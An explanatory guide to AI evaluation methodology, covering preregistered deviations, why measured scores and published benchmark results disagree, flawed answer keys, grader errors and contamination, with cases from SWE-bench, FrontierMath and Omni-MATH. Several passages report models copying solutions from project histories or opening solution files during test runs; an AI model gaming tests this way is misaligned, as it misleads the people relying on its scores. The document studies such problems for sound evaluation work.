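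The empty outputs have a clearer effect on GPT-5.2's average. They make up 18 of its 125 scored outputs, and including them raises its average omission score from 0.64 to 1.13. Gringras presented the same cases as questions from patients and from doctors, and 17 of the 18 empty outputs were replies to doctors. When they are included, GPT-5.2 seems to leave out more in its answers to doctors, but when they are excluded, it leaves out more in its answers to patients, as the other five models do.

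Either rule is defensible. A 4 seems fair because a user who gets a blank reply has received no help. But 85 of the 86 empty outputs in the main run had reached the 2,048-token limit, and Gringras did not record the provider's reason for stopping. A safety filter may have blocked them, or the model may have used up its tokens before writing anything visible. If the model ran out of tokens, the 4s partly measure the limit the evaluator chose.

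Readers can find the five-of-six result because Gringras reports it and sets out the registered and actual analyses side by side. But disclosing a departure doesn't always fix the problem it causes. Of the 785 scores behind most results, 540 came from a pilot whose data the registration had excluded. Gringras also skipped a registered check that would have compared the AI judge's scores with doctors' scores and led to a new judging prompt if they agreed too little. Only seven answers have scores from both, and on these the judge averaged 1.43 while the two doctors averaged 0.14 and 0.00. The doctors used a more lenient rubric, so the gap doesn't prove that the judge was too harsh, but the skipped check was the most likely way to find out.

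Xu and Chen's plan for their fourth study had a much stricter rule. Any deviation would make every claim in the study descriptive, so they could report the numbers but not say that a claim had met its registered criteria. They had also promised to record hashes of all the requests before one stage of the test, but their software saved each request and its hash just before sending it. They disclosed this before that stage began but did not consider it a deviation.

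After Xu and Chen had read the results, a review by the AI coding tool Codex concluded that, under their own rule, they had deviated from their plan. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but 5 of the 12 claims lost the label "criteria met". The other three studies were unaffected.

This rule is hard to bend, and here the researchers lost favourable labels because of it. But it penalises a late hash as severely as a changed outcome, which might tempt a team to leave small departures out of the log. Carro and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and accept any deviation that the team explains clearly. That seems too lenient for changes made after the results are known, because a team can usually find a good reason for a convenient change.

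A workable compromise is to classify each claim by whether anyone had seen scores before the change and whether the registered analysis is still possible. If nobody had seen a score, the claim can stay confirmatory, and the evaluator reports the result with and without the change where both exist. If anyone had seen scores, the registered analysis remains the main result and the new one is exploratory. If the team can no longer run the registered analysis, the claim becomes descriptive.

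### The deviation log for the example

Xu and Chen recorded the date and reason for each departure, the rule that applied and which outputs they had seen by then. The last item is the easiest to forget and the hardest to reconstruct, so the evaluator should write each entry on the day of the departure. The log below leaves out the refusals, the time-outs and the five restarts after the outage because the plan already has rules for them. It also leaves out any wrong stored answer found after scoring, which the evaluator handles through the registered audit.

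| Date and departure | Known at the time | Reason | Effect on the primary outcome | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December: the evaluator updates the library that connects the harness to the provider. | 90 tasks had finished. Nobody had seen a score. | The old version stopped connecting after the outage. | None found. Ten development tasks ran normally after the update. | Confirmatory |
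| 17 December: the evaluator repeats four tasks, one day after the registered run dates. | The colleague knew which runs had opened the solution programs. Nobody had seen a score. | The plan has no rule for solutions that the model finds. | 70.0 percent. With the original four outputs, which all pass, it would be 71.0. | Confirmatory. The model misses the threshold either way, and the report gives both scores. |
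| 18 December: the average cost per task leaves out the five interrupted tasks. | All scores | The provider has no cost records for the interrupted attempts. | None | Confirmatory. The cost figure is descriptive. |
| 19 December: a manager asks the evaluator to leave out the 14 refusals, and the evaluator declines. | The model had missed the threshold, and the change would let it pass. | The manager thinks that analysts could reword the refused questions. | None. The report gives 75.3 percent as an exploratory result. | Confirmatory. The model still does not pass. |

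## Finding out why a result and a benchmark disagree

The evaluator in the example measured a score of 70 percent, but the developer of examplemodel-4 reports 85 percent on a public benchmark of 1,000 similar questions. A result and a benchmark conflict when a score is clearly lower or higher than you would expect from other evidence about the same model, such as someone else's score on the same tasks, a score on a similar benchmark, or users' experience with the model.

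Surprisingly high scores need the same investigation as surprisingly low ones, and an audit has to cover passed tasks as well as failed ones. One safeguard is to write an expected range into the plan and investigate any score outside it. During the investigation, the registered score stands and any extra runs count as exploratory.

### The checks in order

The table lists eight possible causes, roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive.

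| Possible cause | Sign that points to it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is within the margin of error | Calculate the margin for the difference, then repeat the run |
| Different versions | Model identifiers, dates or numbers of tasks don't match | Compare the two reports line by line |
| Elicitation and budget | Many runs reach a limit, or the score rises with more time or better tools | Rerun development tasks with a larger budget |
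| Harness faults | Outputs are empty, cut off or missing, or changing a setting has no effect | Read the logs and count the errors |
| Wrong or overly strict key | Several strong models give the same "wrong" answer | Have experts solve the task without seeing the key |
| Grader error | The key is right but the grade is wrong | Regrade with a second grader and have people settle the disagreements |
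| Contamination | The model knows details that the task doesn't mention | Reword the tasks or write new ones |
| The benchmark measures something else | The gap survives every other check, and failures cluster in one kind of task | Sort the tasks by the skills they need |

Looking for more causes after finding one is worthwhile, because several can act together or partly cancel out. The evaluator should estimate how many points each cause could explain. In the example, 6 of the 200 runs reached the time limit, so a longer limit could add at most 3 points. Fixing the 4 unreadable outputs could add up to 2 points, and eliminating the 14 refusals could add up to 7. Even if the model had solved all 24 of these tasks, it would have scored only 82 percent. The rest of the gap must come from the 36 wrong answers or from differences between the two benchmarks.

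### Chance

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the example, that is √(3.2² + 1.1²), or about 3.4 points. The 15-point gap is more than four times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the developer had reported 76 percent, the 6-point gap could easily have been due to chance.

When two teams run the same tasks, comparing their results task by task is a more sensitive test than comparing their overall scores. Suppose a second team scores 78 percent on the evaluator's 200 tasks, 8 points higher than the first run. The formula for independent scores gives a margin of 8.6 points, so the gap looks like noise. But suppose the second run solved 26 tasks that the first failed, and failed 10 that the first solved. If the two setups were equally good, each of these 36 tasks would be equally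 likely to favor either one, and a split this uneven would happen only about 1 percent of the time.

An AI agent's score can vary by several points from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same system will differ by 3 points or more about 16 percent of the time.

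A stable overall score can also hide results on single tasks that vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times in the same configuration. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the 32 scenarios it passed in some runs and failed in others. An evaluator who finds a puzzling failure should therefore rerun that task a few times before looking for a deeper cause.

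### Versions and budgets

Two scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version with 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 did not run reliably on Epoch AI's computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. If a model solved all 484 tasks and none of the other 16, leaving out those 16 would raise its score by 3.2 points. Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect, since models elsewhere had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. Epoch AI's harness upgrade in February 2026 matters more. It raised scores significantly, so Epoch AI's results from before the upgrade aren't comparable with later ones.

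Published scores can change too. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its Astra model. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8 percent in the early afternoon, 78 percent three hours later and 83 percent the next day. Anyone who quotes a published score should save a dated copy of the page.

Elicitation can matter even more than the choice of tasks. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold, the part of a harness that gives an agent its prompts and tools, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Time limits can have a similar effect. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When Anthropic extended the time limits to four hours and used the latest fixes to the tasks, the score was 92.1 percent.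 Because both changes were made together, we can't tell from these scores how much the extra time helped.

**The two scores of o3.** The case of o3 shows how such differences combine. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10 percent, as *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported. The gap is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

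Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's score came from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. The released model solved 10 percent of the later set, or 29 problems. If the later set included all of the earlier one, and all 29 were from the earlier set, the model would still have scored only 16 percent on that set.

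The compute budgets also differed. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's 10 percent. The two organisations may therefore have agreed about what o3 could do with less compute.

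Finally, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model from the one it had shown in December and could not use as much computing. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the two on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The preview scored 76 percent on its low computing setting and 88 percent on its high one, while the released model scored 41 percent on low and 53 percent on medium. These scores don't show how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the computing budget, partly because the two "low" settings differed. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to change one thing at a time, for example by running the released model on the old 180 problems and then raising its budget.

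### Faults in the harness

Faults in the harness often leave visible traces. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. An evaluator can look for this kind of fault by changing a setting that should affect the score and checking that it does.

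Missing outputs are harder to interpret, because the tasks that finish are rarely a random sample. When the ARC Prize Foundation ran o3 on high effort, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82 percent of those answers were correct. That score isn't a fair comparison with the 53 percent on medium effort, because the answers that came back early were more often right and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. Counting the missing puzzles as failures gives about 30 percent. The foundation kept the high-effort result off its leaderboard.

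The computer that runs the tasks can also affect the score. Anthropic found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. In August 2026 the benchmark's maintainers released Terminal-Bench 4.0 with recalibrated time, processor and memory limits, which reduced time-outs and errors.

A harness can also raise scores by letting the model find the answers. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, hid the project history and blocked most internet access during tests built from public code. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this lowered Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score by 9.1 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 7.5, but the older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. The stricter harness may also have blocked some legitimate searches, so these figures could overstate how much the models copied.

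### Wrong or overly strict answer keys

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that the developers of an open-source Python project have already solved. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its new code passes hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote to check their own solution. Those tests can reject a correct solution that differs from the original.

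OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. This produced the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second check, covering the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

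The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In about 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the task description didn't mention. In about 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other 7 had other flaws.

One task from the project pylint has overly strict tests. The task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels in Python code that specify what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developers happened to choose. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of the diagrams can run.

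A task from the mathematics library sympy has tests that are too broad. The task description covers only one problem, which is that `nthroot_mod` misses one solution of a certain kind of equation. The original developers fixed this and two other problems in a single change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

If no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks as stated, the highest score a model can legitimately get is 418 of 500, or about 84 percent. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9 percent. A model with that score could have solved about 97 percent of the tasks that had a fair test, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails almost a fifth of ordinary programming tasks.

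This ceiling is only an estimate, because models may pass some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can sometimes guess a function's name. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so tests that accept incomplete solutions are more likely to be among the 362 tasks that nobody rechecked. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate how many passes were undeserved.

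OpenAI did find signs of the opposite error. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a solution needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced a parameter of this name around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from the project's release notes.

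Impossible tasks lower a score and remembered answers raise it, so the total can look reasonable even when both errors are large. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80 percent. If the first solves none of the 82 flawed tasks, it solved 400 of the 418 sound ones, or 96 percent. If the second solves 31 flawed tasks from memory, it solved only 369 of the 418 sound ones, or 88 percent.

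**The replacement had similar flaws.** In February OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It then audited the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a task whose description asks for one space but whose hidden test accepts only two.

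The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If all the broken tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be about 73 percent by the agents' count and 66 percent by the engineers'. Some flaws make a task easier, though, because the tests check too little. Counting only the other broken tasks as impossible, where this wasn't the main flaw, raises the ceilings to about 77 and 75 percent, still below the best score. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests should have rejected a correct solution to the problem as described. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them or found them during the run.

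OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. It stood to benefit, since its coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on that benchmark, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can fail to recognise a correct answer even when the answer key is right. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba et al., 2026) examines this problem in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 of them, for example to restore missing figures, and set aside 247 that didn't suit automatic grading, such as those asking for a proof. The remaining 4,181 form the clean part of the new version, Omni-MATH-2.

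The researchers then had two judge models grade the same answers to the clean problems. The judges were Omni-Judge, a low-cost model built for this benchmark, and GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

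Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. The effect was largest on hard problems, reaching 12 points for Gemini on the hardest quarter. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a weak judge by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

To see which judge was right, two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or the reference answer was flawed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the rest, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

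The judges disagreed on 8 percent of GPT-5's answers, but the two totals differ by only 1 point. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The mathematicians did not check the answers on which the judges agreed, and both judges may have made the same mistakes there.

Using a better judge doesn't fix an incorrect reference answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2). GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to treat the reference answer as correct, marked this wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted it for a bad reason. Evaluators should therefore check the reference answer of a disputed task before they conclude that the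 grader is at fault.

### Testing for contamination

Finding benchmark answers in training data doesn't show how much they raised the score. Several methods can estimate the effect, but each can miss something.

**Asking the model to recall the task.** OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original solutions. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have leaked them, so another model checked the conversations for leaks. The test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many they would have failed if they hadn't seen them.

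**Removing suspicious tasks.** Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, about 10 points above the ceiling estimated from OpenAI's audit, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 tasks the audit found flawed. Anthropic used another Claude model to estimate how likely it was that each solution was memorized, based on signs such as a distinctive comment repeated from the original solution. It then filtered out the tasks with suspicious solutions. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

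This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than its predecessor. It is weaker evidence that 93.9 percent is an accurate score, because a model can memorize a required function name and write the rest of the code itself. The filter might not detect that, since very little of the text would match.

Most questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts in research papers, were in Anthropic's training data. Anthropic reworded 100 questions so that each had a different answer, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models scored higher on the reworded questions than on the originals. Memorized answers therefore probably did little to raise the original scores, unless the rewording made the questions easier.

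Running a search benchmark without tools can help show how much of a model's score comes from memorisation. A model without web access should rarely be able to answer BrowseComp's questions, but Mythos Preview got 24.0 percent right with no tools and no extended reasoning. Some of its long answers showed deduction, so Anthropic also counted only the short ones. That gave 15.1 percent, which Anthropic considers a better upper estimate of memorisation.

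Sometimes none of these tests is practical. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of illustrated exam questions, in its training data but could write comparable new versions of only a few questions, so it left the benchmark out of the report. In the example, the company's tasks are unpublished, so contamination is more likely to have raised the developer's 85 percent than the evaluator's 70 percent. The evaluator could reword 100 of the public questions and check whether the model scores lower on them.

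### When the benchmark measures something else

If a gap remains after all these checks, both scores may be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 42.3 percent on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gap need not come from an error, because choosing among four answers is a different task from writing a complete proof. Studies of people and real work can reveal larger differences of this kind.

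The evaluator can look for such a difference by sorting the tasks. Suppose that 60 of the company's 200 tables contain duplicate rows, while the public benchmark's tables have none. If 22 of the 36 wrong answers come from those 60 tasks, the model gets 37 percent of them wrong but only 10 percent of the others. This would suggest that the company's tasks test a skill that the public benchmark leaves out.

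But the same pattern would appear if the analysts who wrote the key had sometimes forgotten to remove the duplicates. The evaluator recounts one of the 22 tasks by hand and finds that the stored answer of 421 is wrong. Because this confirms a fault in the key, the evaluator has to complete the registered audit of all 200 tasks before drawing any conclusion about the model's skill.

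## Correcting a benchmark once results are known

The evaluator in the example now knows that at least one stored answer is wrong and that the model is ten tasks short of the 150 it needs to pass. Knowing this can influence the corrections the evaluator makes.

Suppose the evaluator rechecks the failed tasks one by one, corrects the answer key wherever the model was right, and stops when the model reaches 150. Every correction may be justified, but the evaluator used the score to decide when to stop looking. Knowing the score can also influence how the evaluator judges a single task. "How many customers came back in March?" could mean customers who placed a second order in March, or customers who bought something in both February and March. Someone who knows that the model needs one more task is more likely to call this question ambiguous, even without meaning to cheat.

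The company's plan prevents most of this, because it already defines what counts as a fault and requires a check of all 200 tasks. An evaluator whose plan lacks these rules has to write them after seeing the score, so the other safeguards matter more.

### Rechecking the passes as well as the failures

Two reviewers work through all 200 tasks without seeing the model's programs or results. They find 25 wrong stored answers, all in tasks whose tables contain duplicate rows. In 15 of these tasks, the model removed the duplicates but the analyst who wrote the key didn't, so the script rejected a correct program. In the other 10, neither removed the duplicates, so the script accepted a wrong program.

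If the reviewers had checked only the 60 failures, they would have corrected the 15 undeserved failures but missed the 10 undeserved passes. The score would have risen from 140 tasks to 155, or 77.5 percent, and the model would have passed. Correcting both kinds of error gives a score of 145 tasks, or 72.5 percent, which is below the threshold.

In general, let *s* be the share of tasks the model passed, *a* the share of failures that were really correct, and *b* the share of passes that were really wrong. The corrected score is *s* + *a*(1 − *s*) − *bs*. Checking only the failures treats *b* as zero, so the score can only rise. In the example, *a* is 25 percent and *b* is 7 percent, but *b* applies to more than twice as many tasks. Ignoring *b* distorts the score more as models improve. If a model scores 90 percent and a quarter of its failures were really correct, a *b* of 2.8 percent would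 cancel out the gain.

Checking only a sample of the passes takes less work but may not settle whether the model passes. Suppose the reviewers check 50 of the 140 passes at random and find 4 undeserved ones. That suggests about 11 undeserved passes in total and a corrected score of about 72 percent. But the 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 23 undeserved passes, so the corrected score could be between 66 and 75 percent, and at 75 percent the model would pass.

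The company can't base its decision on 72.5 percent either. Its plan rules out basing a decision on this version if more than 20 tasks are faulty, and the reviewers found 25. Before the run, an analyst had solved 50 random tasks and disagreed with the key only once, which suggested far fewer errors. If all the analyst's answers had been right, the chance of finding so few errors would have been less than half a percent. The analyst probably forgot about the duplicates too. People who work together often share habits, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the team.

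The audit also helps explain the gap between the company's score and the developer's. Of the 55 tasks the model now fails, 24 are refusals, time-outs or unreadable outputs, and 31 are wrong answers. The model gave wrong answers on 17 of the 60 tasks with duplicate rows (28 percent) and 14 of the other 140 (10 percent). It has trouble with duplicates, though less than it appeared to under the old answer key.

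ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition benchmark, shows how much the passes can matter. It consists of images that earlier models had misclassified. Selecting images this way also collects wrong labels, because a model that recognises the object correctly will fail on a mislabelled image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares how two ways of correcting the labels affect the score of the best of 103 models. Adding the right answers while still accepting the original ones raised its score from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. On a sample of images where the corrected labels replaced the wrong ones, the score rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the change (−0.2 to 2.2 points) includes zero. In that sample, the model gained credit for 26 percent of its failures but lost it for 13 percent of its passes, because it had named something that wasn't in the picture.

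Corrections that recheck passing answers can also lower scores substantially. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) re-scored stored programs for two coding benchmarks with EvalPlus, which adds many tests to each task. The original tests had passed many incorrect programs, so the score fell from 83.5 to 76.8 percent on HumanEval and from 79.4 to 65.6 percent on MBPP.

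### A procedure for late corrections

An evaluator who discovers a fault after seeing the results can limit the bias by working in this order:

1. Keep the registered score in the report, whatever happens next. In the example, that is 70 percent.
2. Freeze the outputs. Store every program the model wrote and publish a hash of the files, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed attempt.
3. Write the correction rule before looking at any more tasks. It should say what counts as a fault, who decides, and how many tasks the reviewers will check.
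4. Remove the names of the models, and the grades, from everything the reviewers see.
5. Carry out a two-sided audit, either of all tasks or of random samples from the passes and the failures.
6. Re-score every model in the comparison with the new key, after the reviewers have finished.
7. Publish the result as a new version, with a log of what changed.

Step 4 is difficult when the tasks are too hard for reviewers to solve from scratch, because they then need to see proposed answers. The evaluator can mix the stored answer with answers from several models, in random order and without labels, and ask reviewers which ones are correct. This prevents reviewers from deferring to the stored answer or favouring a particular model.

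Step 6 works only if the questions stay the same. If the evaluator changes just the stored answer from 421 to 412, a script can grade the old programs again in minutes. If the evaluator rewrites an ambiguous question, every model has to attempt the new version, because the old programs were written for the old one. That may be impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn. The evaluator can instead report scores for both old and new models on only the unchanged tasks.

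Reviewers increasingly use AI models to look for errors, which makes it practical to check every task but creates a new conflict of interest. A model is more likely to flag an error in the answer key when its own answer differs, and may miss an error that it shares. If that model is also being compared, the errors it misses will tend to raise its score.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for which 49 mathematicians wrote research-level questions with known answers; 100 questions remain. An AI review of every submission flagged 16 possible problems, after which the mathematicians revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed 3. That review covered both solved and unsolved questions, but the mathematicians gave an extra review only to questions that no model had solved. They also corrected 4 more answers during the test runs, 3 of them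 to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

The later corrections could have changed GPT-5.5 Pro's total by only about three questions. It solved 88 at least once in three attempts, compared with 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, so the corrections can't have affected which model came first, though they might have in a closer contest. The published totals include the corrections, so readers can't see the original scores. Stump and colleagues report that in several cases, writing out a full solution revealed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Requiring a written solution for each stored answer takes little effort and can catch some errors before any model runs.

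### Correcting a task or deleting it

In the example, deleting the faulty tasks gives a different score from correcting them. Deletion is quicker, and it may seem more neutral because nobody has to decide on a new answer.

| What the evaluator does | Tasks passed | Tasks left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original key | 140 | 200 | 70.0% |
| Corrects the 15 faulty failures | 155 | 200 | 77.5% |
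| Deletes the 15 faulty failures | 140 | 185 | 75.7% |
| Corrects all 25 faulty tasks | 145 | 200 | 72.5% |
| Deletes all 25 faulty tasks | 130 | 175 | 74.3% |

Deleting only the faulty tasks that the model was marked as failing would let it pass, as would correcting only those tasks. Deleting all 25 faulty tasks is fairer, but it still gives the model almost 2 points more than correcting them all. The model really solved 15 of the 25, or 60 percent, which is below its rate on the other tasks, so deleting them makes the benchmark easier.

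This will probably happen often, because tasks that the people writing the key get wrong tend to be hard for models too. Deletion also changes what the benchmark measures. The company's analysts often work with tables that contain duplicates, and deleting the 25 tasks would remove almost half the tasks that test this. The plan therefore allows the evaluator to delete a task only if it has no single right answer.

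The difference can be much larger than 2 points. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions by experts in many fields. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), outside experts re-graded its physics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0 to 75.7 percent. The experts attributed most of the errors they identified to the benchmark rather than the models.

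The published percentages are consistent with 202 questions before the audit and 116 after it. If those totals are right, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 382 correct answers in 808 attempts to 365 in 464. The number of correct answers fell slightly, but the score rose to 78.7 percent because the question set shrank by more than 40 percent. Removing a question that has no valid answer is reasonable, but the new score measures performance only on the remaining questions, which may be easier than those removed.

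Experts applied the same approach to three benchmarks made from public physics problems. Corrected scores were 46 points higher on average, and the experts blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in 4. These figures are strong evidence that the original scores were too low. However, all 152 cases involved answers that had been marked wrong, so the counts provide little evidence about wrong answers that had been marked correct.

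### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is an especially useful case because Epoch AI published several estimates of its error rate before correcting it.

| Date | Estimated share of problems with errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second reviews of a random sample |
| October 2025 | 2% known, 10% assumed to be safe | Errors that people had reported |
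| May 2026 | About a third | AI-assisted review, before human checks |
| June 2026 | 42% | The finished review |

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, gave the first estimate of its error rate. Epoch AI later said its estimate at the original release was 7 percent. The true rate was at least six times higher than either figure. The first reviewers checked a random sample, which is normally good practice because it avoids a biased selection of problems, but it doesn't help reviewers find the errors in them. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical, so a reviewer could easily agree with a solution that contained a slip.

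Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice dated 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid, but said it would publish new scores only after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest part. In total, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Version 1 remains available.

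Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that rankings were similar on the new version but all scores were higher. The next table compares the two versions for models scored on both.

| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tier 4 | 17% | 32% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's version 1 scores come from Epoch AI, and its version 2 scores come from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results. For GPT-5.2, the new score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* and the old one from an Epoch AI chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The GPT-5.2 comparison is less certain because the old score is for the model's "xhigh" reasoning setting, while the new one has no stated setting.

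Errors in the old answer key may alone explain such large jumps, with little difference in the model's ability between the two tests. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro passed none of the flawed problems on version 1. Its 145 passes in Tiers 1–3 would then all come from the 162 to 172 private problems without errors (the exact number depends on how many of the flawed ones were public), a success rate of 84 to 90 percent. Its rate on version 2 was 82 percent. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives 58 to 62 percent, compared with 59 percent on version 2.

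Deleting problems had little effect on the score in Tiers 1–3, where removing 5 problems that the model had failed would raise it by less than 1 point. In Tier 4, removing 7 of 48 private problems could account for up to 6 of the 21 points.

The errors also change the interpretation of an earlier claim about the limits of AI. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI counted the problems in Tiers 1–3 that any model had ever solved. The best single run solved 29 percent of the 290 problems, while well over a hundred runs of different models together solved 165, or 57 percent. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 70 percent even with unlimited repeats. It allowed for errors in 10 percent of the problems and concluded that about 20 percent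 were probably beyond the models of the time.

Only about 57 percent of the problems in Tiers 1–3 turned out to be free of errors, the same share that models had already solved at least once. The match may be partly a coincidence, because models had probably solved some problems that Epoch AI later revised, for instance where it clarified the wording without changing the answer. But errors in the answer key must explain a good part of the apparent limit. More than 40 percent of the problems were faulty, so it is unlikely that another 20 percent were sound but too hard.

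To look for hidden potential, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. This would be good evidence that the problems are hard if they were sound, but when a stored answer is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong however many attempts the model gets. Epoch AI could also have checked whether GPT-5 kept giving the same "wrong" answer to a problem. Such agreement wouldn't prove the answer right, but it would show which problems an expert should check first.

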